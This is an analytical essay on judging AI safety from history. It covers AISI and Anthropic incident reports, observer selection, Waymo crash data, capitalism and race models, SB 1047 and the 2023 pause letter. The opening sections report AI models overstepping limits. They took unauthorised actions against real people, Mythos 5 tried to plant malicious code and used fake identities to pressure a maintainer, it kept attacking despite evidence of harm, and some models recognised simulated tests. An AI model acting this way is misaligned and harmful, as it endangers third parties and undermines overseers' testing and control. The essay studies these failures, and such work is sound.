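In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Incident Report*, which covers 122 runs of one of its own tests, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI has found no resulting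 real-world harm.

| Case | What failed | Who detected it | Time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude incidents | Anthropic and Irregular did not check that the tests were offline, and did not monitor them closely enough | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about three months |
| Fourth Claude incident | The same controls, and then Anthropic's first search | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | About seven months |
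| AISI's test | AISI allowed internet access without monitoring designed for the test | AISI's general security monitoring | About three days |

In each case, an institution failed to contain a model and later detected the failure. AISI's detection is more impressive because its own alarm went off while the tests were still running. Anthropic's routine procedures missed its incidents for months, and its pre-release audits did not reveal that its models would behave so badly. But once Anthropic started looking, it found the first three incidents within a day.

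Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have looked only a week or two later. AISI's alarm went off a week after the disclosure and involved an Anthropic model, so it would probably have prompted a similar search. AISI's discovery would then have been a redirecting event.

Neither institution can take full credit for limiting the harm, because the maintainer refused the code and PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package. AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

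The tests also helped create the danger they were meant to measure. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its generally available model Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. A government that required more tests of this kind without better containment might therefore cause more intrusions. But with fewer tests, developers and governments might learn about the behaviour only after customers were using the models.

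### What the incidents predict

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. In Anthropic's original search, the figure for all its models was six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rates differ so much partly because AISI had given all 43 runs internet access, while Anthropic's denominator included every run in which a model could have obtained it. AISI's runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

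The incidents' disclosure dates are also misleading. A chart based on them would show no incidents in the first half of 2026 and a cluster from July, although some took place in January and April. Further searches may find more. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had by then scanned about 40,000 of its older test records for similar behaviour. AISI has since introduced real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), and it resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Better monitoring could raise next year's count even if the models behave better.

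Anthropic also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had believed that everything they found was part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that excused their actions, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Closing the open connection would prevent a repeat if that was the whole problem, but if the models are inclined to ignore signs of harm, similar trouble could occur wherever people give them difficult tasks and broad access.

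AISI and Anthropic investigated this with simulated histories, much as March, Sproull and Tamuz would have advised. One reason AISI (2026) gives is that people increasingly let models do long tasks unsupervised. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted AISI's most serious run from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

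Those 25 samples leave a lot of uncertainty, since a result of 3 out of 25 fits true rates from about 3% to 31%. Even if the model had never attacked in those samples, the true rate could have been as high as 12% by the rule of three. But the researchers could change one piece of information and run the same situation again, which nobody can do with a government or a company, so the replays can separate causes in a way that the original incident could not.

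It is less clear whether the results apply outside the simulator. In Anthropic's own reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised simulations too often. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence.

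Simulations can also reveal dangers before anything happens in the real world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests before the model's public release, the model made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI clearly detected a danger early. To show that its warning made anyone safer, we would also need to know what OpenAI changed in response.

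### Histories that leave nobody to study them

Another reason an uneventful past may be weak evidence of safety is that nobody would be here to record a catastrophe that had killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this observer selection makes people underestimate the risk of extinction from events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the histories with survivors, the share that contain a catastrophe is:

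PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues take the probability of a catastrophe, P, as 0.5 and the probability that people survive it, Q, as 0.1. Out of 1,000 worlds, 500 would have the catastrophe, and people would survive in 50 of those. With the 500 worlds that had no catastrophe, that leaves 550 worlds with people in them. People would find traces of a catastrophe in only 50 of these, or 9%. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

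Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument leaves out some of the evidence. Survivors know that their past looks quiet, but they also know that they survived, which is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out, so a long historical record is still a reliable guide to risk.

We can check this by comparing a dangerous world, where P is 0.5, with a safer one, where P is 0.1. Q is 0.1 in both.

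| Evidence | Probability in the safer world | Probability in the dangerous world | Ratio favouring the safer world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| The past was quiet, given survival | 0.989 | 0.909 | 1.09 |
| Both together | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.80 |

Once we assume that we survived, the quiet past adds very little evidence, which is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. But an observer on Mars who watched the Earth go through the period without a catastrophe would get the same combined ratio of 1.8. That observer would have been there whatever happened on Earth, so observer selection makes no difference to the combined ratio.

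The dispute is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a woman who catches only large fish because her net has six-inch holes. If the holes are there by chance, her catch is not evidence about small fish. If she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, but in the second she can still draw a conclusion about them. Thomas thinks our survival is informative in the same way, because its probability depends on how dangerous the world is. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, objects more generally that selection problems arise with any kind of entity and need no special theory for observers.

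Thomas has the better argument for this model, because leaving out the evidence of survival throws away information that the survivors have. But his result offers little reassurance about AI, because it concerns long records with a constant risk, and the history of frontier AI is short and its risk is probably changing. Observer selection matters only for disasters that leave almost nobody alive, and most harms that AI safety institutions try to prevent, including very large ones, would leave many witnesses.

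Ordinary survivorship bias is more likely to mislead a historian of AI. If companies that suffer terrible accidents go bankrupt, a study of the companies still operating in 2030 will find good safety records whatever rules they followed. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the companies in 2026 and tracking all of them, including the ones that close.

### Harms that happen often enough to count

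Safety is much easier to judge when accidents are common, as they are with cars. In November 2026 Fortune reported an analysis by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, of more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over that distance, Waymo's cars would have had about 180. Chance alone could plausibly move that number between about 154 and 206, which would still put the estimated reduction between 79% and 85%. The main doubts are therefore about the comparison rather than chance. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on whether the human drivers in the comparison faced similar roads, traffic and weather, and on whether people report minor crashes to the police as reliably as Waymo records its own.

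Deaths are much harder to compare, even over so many miles. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to cause about three over the same distance. If the cars reduced deaths by 82%, we would expect 0.6. One death would be unsurprising at either rate, so we could not tell from it whether the cars prevent deaths as effectively as they prevent injuries.

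The average is also little help in estimating the risk of a failure that affects every car at once. A faulty software update could reach the whole fleet on the same day, and the millions of miles already driven would be evidence about the old software.

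## Would a different economic system have made AI slower or safer?

Many critics of AI companies blame capitalism for both the speed of AI development and its dangers. That claim contains several narrower ones, which we can compare with the history of Soviet and Chinese technology and with mathematical models of the race between companies.

### The argument over Lovely's article

The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely made the case against capitalism in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. He described the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity," with huge companies trying to make AI more powerful and profitable on one side and civil society groups whose values often clash with profit on the other.

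In an online discussion of the article, Lovely explained why companies might pursue AGI harder than governments. A company that replaces workers with machines can greatly increase its profits. A government wants growth and military strength, but must weigh these against social stability and popular support, which mass automation could threaten. Lovely also thought companies were more likely to pass the risk of a catastrophe on to the public, while governments were more likely to pay to reduce it. Current Affairs, another left-wing magazine, similarly argues that the money at stake gives companies "an incentive to ignore safety risks".

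Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, agreed that competition between companies makes safety harder but doubted that another system would do much better. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of GDP on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. Its safety record was no better than that of capitalist countries. Grunewald added that the Chinese state promotes AI for reasons of security, control and growth that would exist even without markets.

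Another commenter, who mostly favours capitalism, argued that it does speed up AI, because progress depends on buying enormous numbers of chips and people who own chips can keep the income from them. Officials in a planned economy could order the same purchases but would gain little personally. Grunewald accepted this but thought the difference too small to make the economic system a useful target for people worried about extinction. Lovely said he had described the world as it is and made few claims about other systems. The philosopher David Chalmers had told him that socialist societies would face strong pressure to build AGI.

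By the end, the two sides agreed on more than the article's slogan suggests. Both thought that capitalism probably speeds up AI and that countries with other systems would want AI too. They still disagreed about how much difference capitalism makes. Grunewald's point about targets is separate, because capitalism could speed up AI more than the lack of a particular law does and still be a worse target for a campaign. Suppose that replacing capitalism would delay AI by three years, but a campaign to replace it has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. The expected delay from that campaign is about one day. A campaign for a law that would delay AI by two months, with a 20% chance of passing, has an expected delay of 12 days.

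### Dividing capitalism into parts

"No capitalism" changes too much to be a minimal rewrite of history, and it doesn't specify a replacement. Soviet planning, worker-owned companies and democratic public ownership would each have produced a different history. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* observes that socialist theories of technology usually end by proposing to reorganise workplaces or decision-making, and seldom describe a whole alternative to capitalism.

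It is easier to divide the economic system into parts that vary separately. The table lists five of these parts and the effects we would expect from more of each.

| Part | Expected effect on speed | Expected effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Private returns on computing capital | Faster, because investors buy more chips | Unclear: more pressure to sell early, but more money for safety research |
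| Competition between companies | Faster, if being first brings a large reward | Less safe if companies cut testing to keep up; safer if customers can leave careless ones |
| Rivalry between states | Faster, especially for military uses | Less safe, because states hide their work and fear falling behind |
| Liability for harm | Slower, because companies test for longer | Safer, if companies can and must pay for the damage |
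| Freedom to criticise | Unclear: opponents can block projects, but critics also expose failing ones | Safer, because people learn about faults sooner |

None of these parts is unique to capitalism. Planned economies have taken part in arms races, and capitalist governments have censored critics and protected companies from lawsuits. "Safer" can also cover different harms. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, worries that AI will corrode democracy by concentrating capital even if it works as intended. In this section, "safer" refers to accidents, misuse and loss of control.

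### The Soviet network that nobody built

The Soviet Union had excellent mathematicians, a government that wanted computers, and no private investors. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters describes its repeated attempts to build a civilian computer network. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military computer scientist, proposed letting economic planners use the army's computers when they were idle. His superiors removed him from his post. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who ran a research institute in Kyiv, began promoting a more ambitious system called OGAS. It would have connected a centre in Moscow to as many as 200 regional centres and 20,000 terminals in factories and offices.

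The Politburo, the country's top decision-making body, considered OGAS in October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, partly because he feared losing power to the rival Central Statistical Administration. The Politburo approved separate computer centres but not the national network that would have connected them. By then, American researchers had begun using Defense Department money to connect universities through ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Peters concludes that the Americans succeeded through public funding and cooperation, while Soviet institutions competed with one another for money and power.

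This history fits the argument about private returns fairly well, because nobody could profit from owning OGAS and several officials could lose from it. But ARPANET was not built for private profit either, and competition continued in the Soviet Union without private companies. The Soviet military did build long-distance computer networks for air and missile defence. Rivalry with the United States apparently gave officials a reason to cooperate that economic planning did not.

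The United States and the Soviet Union differed in more than their economic systems. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet output per person in 1973 was a little over a third of the American level. The Second World War had killed about 27 million Soviet people and wrecked much of the country's industry. From 1949, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries. Each of these would have slowed Soviet computing under any economic system, so the computing gap between the countries probably overstates the effect of planning.

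Borrowing biases the comparison the other way. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base a new family of computers on IBM's System/360. The first models appeared in about 1972, seven years after IBM began delivering the originals. In a world without capitalism, Soviet engineers would have had no IBM machine to copy and might have taken longer. But they might also have kept developing their own designs, some of which were very good.

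East and West Germany are a closer match, since they were one country until 1945. East Germany spent heavily on microelectronics and presented a one-megabit memory chip in 1988, a few years after Japanese companies began selling them. It never produced the chip in large numbers. This makes it harder to blame culture or education for the Soviet lag. But East Germany had also lost factories to the Soviet Union as reparations, and it faced the same export restrictions. Planning probably slowed civilian computing, but we can't say by how many years.

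### Accidents without shareholders

In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, and two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

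The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. According to a 1992 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, tests at another plant in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of reactors of this type. The designers said they would correct the problem but did not do so in time, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand how dangerous it was.

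No shareholders profited from either project, so serious carelessness does not require a profit motive. The two accidents do not show that planned economies are more dangerous, because Grunewald chose them for their severity. A critic could cite the 1984 gas leak at an American-controlled pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. A fair test would compare accident rates in similar plants under both systems, but Soviet secrecy makes those rates hard to establish.

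The cases are more useful as evidence about secrecy. At both Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl, officials withheld information that people could have used to protect themselves. Later Soviet history helps separate the effects of secrecy from those of economics, because in the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev allowed much more public criticism while the state still owned nearly all industry. Protesters then campaigned against reactors, the government abandoned a nearly finished plant in Crimea in 1989, and Ukraine's parliament voted to halt new reactors in 1990. The Chernobyl disaster and the failing economy also contributed, but officials in a planned economy evidently could respond to critics once people were freer to speak.

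Union Carbide, the American parent company of the Bhopal plant, settled the Indian government's claims for $470 million in 1989. Courts can force private companies to pay for damage, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $5 billion, or 5% of that. Governments sometimes reduce liability further. Since 1957, American law has limited what nuclear companies must pay for an accident.

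*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe AI even when the danger is human extinction. Companies would have to pay something in advance, for example through compulsory insurance, because nobody could sue afterwards. Few AI companies have faced such a requirement, so there is little history against which to test the argument.

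### Public and private money in China

China has both private companies and a powerful state, which makes it a useful case for separating the effects of private returns from those of state rivalry. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. Models with different designs can't be ranked by parameters alone, but the state had shown it would pay for very large ones without a commercial product in view.

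Private companies have since built most of China's leading models. The hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the company's research. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. The state has helped by setting up a chip investment fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan of capital, and several city governments have invested in the AI company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The state also delays some products. Baidu waited for official approval before opening its chatbot to everyone in August 2023, five months after unveiling it.

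The timing suggests that private competition mattered more than the national plan. The plan had been in force for five years when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the rush of Chinese chatbots came only after that. Some evidence also supports Lovely's view that companies want AGI more than governments do. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal, while the government's "AI Plus" programme of 2025 is mostly about spreading existing kinds of AI through the economy. Public statements are weak evidence, though, and a government might keep a military project secret.

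Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres. That is more than eight times the capital of the Chinese chip fund. The comparison supports the argument about private returns, but these companies are unusually wealthy, and American export rules limit how many advanced chips their Chinese rivals can buy. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) attributes the constant pursuit of expensive new models in the United States to market incentives rather than to the technology.

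The economic system seems to predict safety poorly. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades, the three failing companies were American, Chinese and French. The grades depend partly on what companies disclose, and three companies are too few to compare countries, but a careless company can evidently exist in any of the three countries.

### The Chicago race model

Historical cases can't easily isolate the effect of competition between companies, so economists have tried to do it mathematically. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race in which each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Shifting resources to safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI and reduces the company's chance of reaching it first. The winner gains a very valuable prize, while a catastrophe harms every company, including those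 that did not cause it.

Adding companies makes this race faster and more dangerous, even if the industry's total resources stay the same, because each company shifts resources from safety to speed. If the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would also affect companies that had dropped out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

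A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every company 100, and each of N companies is equally likely to win. If the chance of catastrophe is d, each company's expected payoff is:

(1 − d) × 100/N − d × 100

| Companies racing | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff for each | Payoff for one that drops out while the rest race |
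|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 13 | −10 |
| 3 | 38% | −17 | −25 |
| 4 | 45% | −31 | −38 |

With three companies, each expects to lose 17 by racing. All three would prefer that nobody raced, because each would then lose nothing. But a company that drops out alone still faces the danger from the other two and expects to lose 25, so it keeps racing. This result depends on how much one company's departure reduces the risk. If dropping out cut the chance of catastrophe from 38% to 15%, a company would expect to lose only 15 by leaving, and would leave.

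Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes escape the trap by convincingly promising to move slowly and spend more on safety. Its rivals then feel less pressure and slow down too. This is a problem for voluntary policies, because a promise that a company can drop, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, gives its rivals little reason to slow down.

The model also suggests that a government project designed to put safety first could improve outcomes and make private companies more cautious. But this assumes a cautious government, which public ownership doesn't guarantee. The Soviet government, for example, ran a biological weapons programme.

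In the model, giving companies more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on danger depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because companies spend some of them on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with two companies, even if it would reduce the danger in one with ten.

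### When other models disagree

One of the three economists had already reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes a model in which each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology, and the least careful player determines the risk for everyone. In the model, one developer would be safer than two, but adding a third makes the players less reckless.

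The difference comes from how much a small increase in recklessness improves a player's chance of winning. In Polborn's model, the pressure to be reckless is proportional to:

(N − 1) × π ÷ [N × (N + π)]

N is the number of players, and π is the value of winning divided by the harm from a catastrophe. When π is 0.5, the pressure falls from 0.100 with two players to 0.095 with three and 0.083 with four. When π is 3, it is 0.300 with two, 0.333 with three and 0.321 with four. So even within this model, two players produce the most pressure only when π is small enough. To say whether a third frontier developer made AI more dangerous, we would have to know how much the companies' leaders valued winning.

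Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two of the parts in the first table: the contest for commercial leadership, and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger it creates, which is close to a lack of liability. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months with three competing companies and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set every company's research effort to suit their joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

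No single percentage of that gap in risk is the true share due to competition, because the two causes multiply each other and the result depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap. In Gan's less dangerous case, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69%. The average over both orders in that case is 44%, so removing the contest second closes only about 19%.

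More basically, these figures should not be treated as findings about real companies because Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, then adjusted the strength of competition until the model produced that result. Gan attributed to competition whatever the other causes left unexplained, so other reasons for moving fast, such as a founder's ambition or fear of China, would have counted as competition too.

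Gan's most interesting result for the debate about capitalism is that if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Such sharing resembles common ownership of research more than it resembles regulation. Gan points out that real companies publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who can use whatever they publish.

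A single company's restraint achieves much less in this model than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is more hopeful. Companies in the Chicago model choose their speed once, but this paper models two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. They race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, even companies that care only about profit hold back, because a disaster would end their profits. At levels of danger in between, either outcome is possible.

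They measure danger against a safety threshold that rises as safety research improves. Racing together is worth less to the companies than keeping pace with that threshold once the effective yearly hazard exceeds:

(1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both race. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety progresses at half the top speed, the threshold is a 10% yearly hazard. Even above that threshold, each company must resist racing ahead alone, which is more tempting when capabilities are hidden. Profit can therefore encourage restraint, but perhaps only when the danger is greater than the public would tolerate.

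### Races between governments

Governments can fall into the same trap without any companies. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a race between the United States and China. Cooperation gives both countries the most growth, but in the simplest version each does better by sabotaging the other. Dung's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing doesn't serve a country's interests, because it increases the risk of catastrophe and makes it harder for safety researchers to help, while winning may bring less power than expected. If Dung is right, mistaken beliefs about the payoffs could keep countries racing when cooperation would serve them better.

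Nuclear weapons show that a government in a race will accept a strange risk even when it isn't building something to sell. Polborn recounts that scientists on the Manhattan Project feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, said he would stop the project if the chance was above about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the scientists had the right theory. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb released two and a half times as much energy as its designers had predicted, because they had misjudged one of the ingredients.

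### What a model can add to the history

A model can show that a cause is sufficient under stated assumptions. The Chicago model shows that companies can join a race that they expect to leave them worse off, even if they are neither foolish nor indifferent to extinction. It also shows why a company's decision to race doesn't prove that its leaders consider the danger small.

Showing that companies raced for this reason between 2023 and 2026 would require evidence from inside them, which no model can provide. The Chicago model implies that companies move resources from safety to speed as competitors enter, while Polborn's earlier model can imply the opposite. Records of how much computing power each developer used for safety research before and after a new rival appeared would help to decide between the two models. So would documents showing that managers shortened a test because another company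 was about to release an AI model. Without such records, the choice between the two economic models depends mostly on which assumptions seem reasonable.

### Verdicts on the five parts

A world without private AI companies would probably have developed AI more slowly, as long as there was no capitalist country to copy. It is much less clear that this world would have been safer. Its safety would have depended heavily on whether its governments were rivals and whether people could report faults, and who owns the computers doesn't determine either of those.

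| Part | Verdict on speed | Verdict on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Private returns on computing capital | Very probably made AI faster, by an unknown amount | Unclear, because the same money pays for capabilities, products and safety research |
| Competition between companies | Probably made AI faster, as the timing of China's response to ChatGPT suggests | Probably made AI less safe, but the effect of each extra company is uncertain |
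| Rivalry between states | Probably made AI somewhat faster, and could have sustained development without capitalism | Probably made AI less safe, judging mainly from nuclear and biological weapons |
| Liability for harm | Too weak so far to have slowed AI much | Could reduce ordinary accidents, but companies can't pay for the worst ones |
| Freedom to criticise | Unclear, since critics can delay good projects and bad ones | Very probably made AI safer, with the best support from the Soviet cases |

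## Would stricter regulation have made AI slower or safer?

A single law is a much smaller change to history than a new economic system, so its effects should be easier to trace. Those effects still depend on whether the law delays a model's training, delays only its release, or changes how a company tests it. California's governor could have signed SB 1047 in 2024, the leading developers could have accepted a six-month pause in 2023, or Congress could have required licences for frontier models from 2023. In each case, an analyst has to work out how much a delay at one company would have delayed AI as a whole.

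### From one company's delay to everyone's

Suppose a rule holds the leading developer back by 12 months, while a rival outside the rule is 4 months behind. The rival gets there 4 months after the leader would have, so the frontier (the best capability anyone has reached) moves back by 4 months rather than 12. This is displacement, because for the other 8 months the rule has only changed who is in front. Suppose also that developers later recover half of the 4 months, because chips and ideas kept accumulating in the meantime. This catch-up leaves a net delay of 2 months:

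net delay = (the smaller of D and G) × (1 − c) = 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2

D is the leader's delay, G is the gap between the leader and the nearest rival not covered by the regulation, and c is the share of the delay that developers later recover. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 2-month delay leaves the best models with about two-thirds of the horizon they would otherwise have had.

A rule that delays the leader by less than its lead over the nearest rival delays the frontier by the same amount. If the rule delays the leader by one month, and a rival it doesn't affect is four months behind, the leader still arrives first and the frontier is delayed by the full month. If the rule delays the leader by twelve months instead, the rival arrives first, and the frontier is delayed by four months, only three more than before.

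The rule can also change the gap. The table keeps the leader's delay at 12 months and ignores catch-up.

| What happens to the nearest uncovered rival | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|
| It keeps to its own timetable, 4 months behind | 4 months |
| It had been learning from the leader's models and loses 3 months without them | 7 months |
| It gains the leader's customers and engineers and saves a month | 3 months |
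| Other governments copy the rule, so the nearest uncovered rival is 10 months behind | 10 months |
| The rule covers everyone | 12 months |

Displacement is strong when close rivals have their own chips and engineers, or when someone has already published the weights of a comparable model. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so controls work only at certain chokepoints. Displacement is weaker when rivals depend on the leader's research, or when everyone needs chips from a supplier that the rule can reach. Catch-up is strong when waiting companies keep buying chips and running small experiments, and weak when the rule limits chips or when developers need each model to help build the next.

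Falling training costs add to displacement over time. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, accept that regulation could restrain AI, but think this would generally require lasting global coordination, partly because training keeps getting cheaper. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a $100 million model would cost about $11 million after two years, and many more organisations could afford one.

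### SB 1047 signed instead of vetoed

SB 1047 passed California's Senate by 32 to 1 and its Assembly by 48 to 16, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. An override would have needed 27 votes in the Senate, according to the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), and 54 in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received there. It is therefore much more plausible that Newsom could have signed the bill than that the legislature could have overridden his veto.

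The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), included in AGORA's database of AI laws, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with some expensive modified versions. Before training one, a developer would have needed strong cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage in certain ways, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

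The law would have required neither official permission nor a minimum wait, so it would probably have slowed AI very little. Even if the extra testing had delayed a release by a month, no rival that the law didn't cover was close enough to overtake the leader in that time. A lawsuit after an accident could have delayed one company for longer, but not necessarily its competitors.

The effect on safety depends on how much the law would have changed companies' practices. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, SB 1047, and that Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Yet the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the requirements light, because they broadly matched what these developers already claimed to do. If the committee was right, the law would have changed the most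 at companies with the weakest practices. Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and didn't publish one until August. SB 1047 would have required xAI to have a written protocol before training such a model and recorded tests before releasing it.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. DeepSeek's reported training cost supports part of this objection. The company put the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, at about $5.6 million, far below the bill's threshold. The bill would also have missed much of what went wrong in 2026, because its limits on risky models exempted use solely for "reasonable evaluation", and the intrusions by Claude models happened during security tests.

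After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group. The same committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes how the group's report led to a narrower bill based on transparency, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law was a partial redirecting event, since it required developers to publish safety plans but did not require annual audits or a shutdown mechanism.

A claim about SB 1047 is therefore strongest for 2025, when California had neither law. It can reasonably extend to the end of 2026 if it concerns the remaining differences between the two. Even then, it assumes Congress would not have blocked SB 1047. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The measure failed in the Senate, but companies facing SB 1047 would have had more reason to lobby for the ban.

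With these limits, the most defensible claim is that a signature would have made AI very slightly slower and a few companies more careful.

### A six-month pause in 2023

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. No leading developer agreed to pause.

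This counterfactual is weaker than one that changes only a signature, because several competing companies would have had to change their plans at once. Virmajoki would still allow us to assume that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed, and to ask what would have followed.

A six-month pause might have had little effect on OpenAI at first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google, which announced in May that it was training its Gemini models, had more to lose. It released the strongest first-generation model in February 2024, and a full six-month pause could have delayed that release to about August.

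Little work would have shifted to other developers, because hardly anyone outside these companies was within six months of GPT-4. The companies themselves would have made up more of the lost time. The letter did not ask them to stop buying chips, so they could have resumed training with more of them. If a company doubled its chips during the pause, a four-month training run would take about two months, recovering two of the six months lost. Better methods from small experiments might recover another month or two. The next generation of models would then have arrived roughly two to four months later than without a pause.

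Any claim about what the pause would have done becomes very uncertain for the period after the end of 2024. By then companies had begun improving models by training them to reason at length before answering, and nobody knows whether a pause on large models would have delayed that work or led researchers to it sooner.

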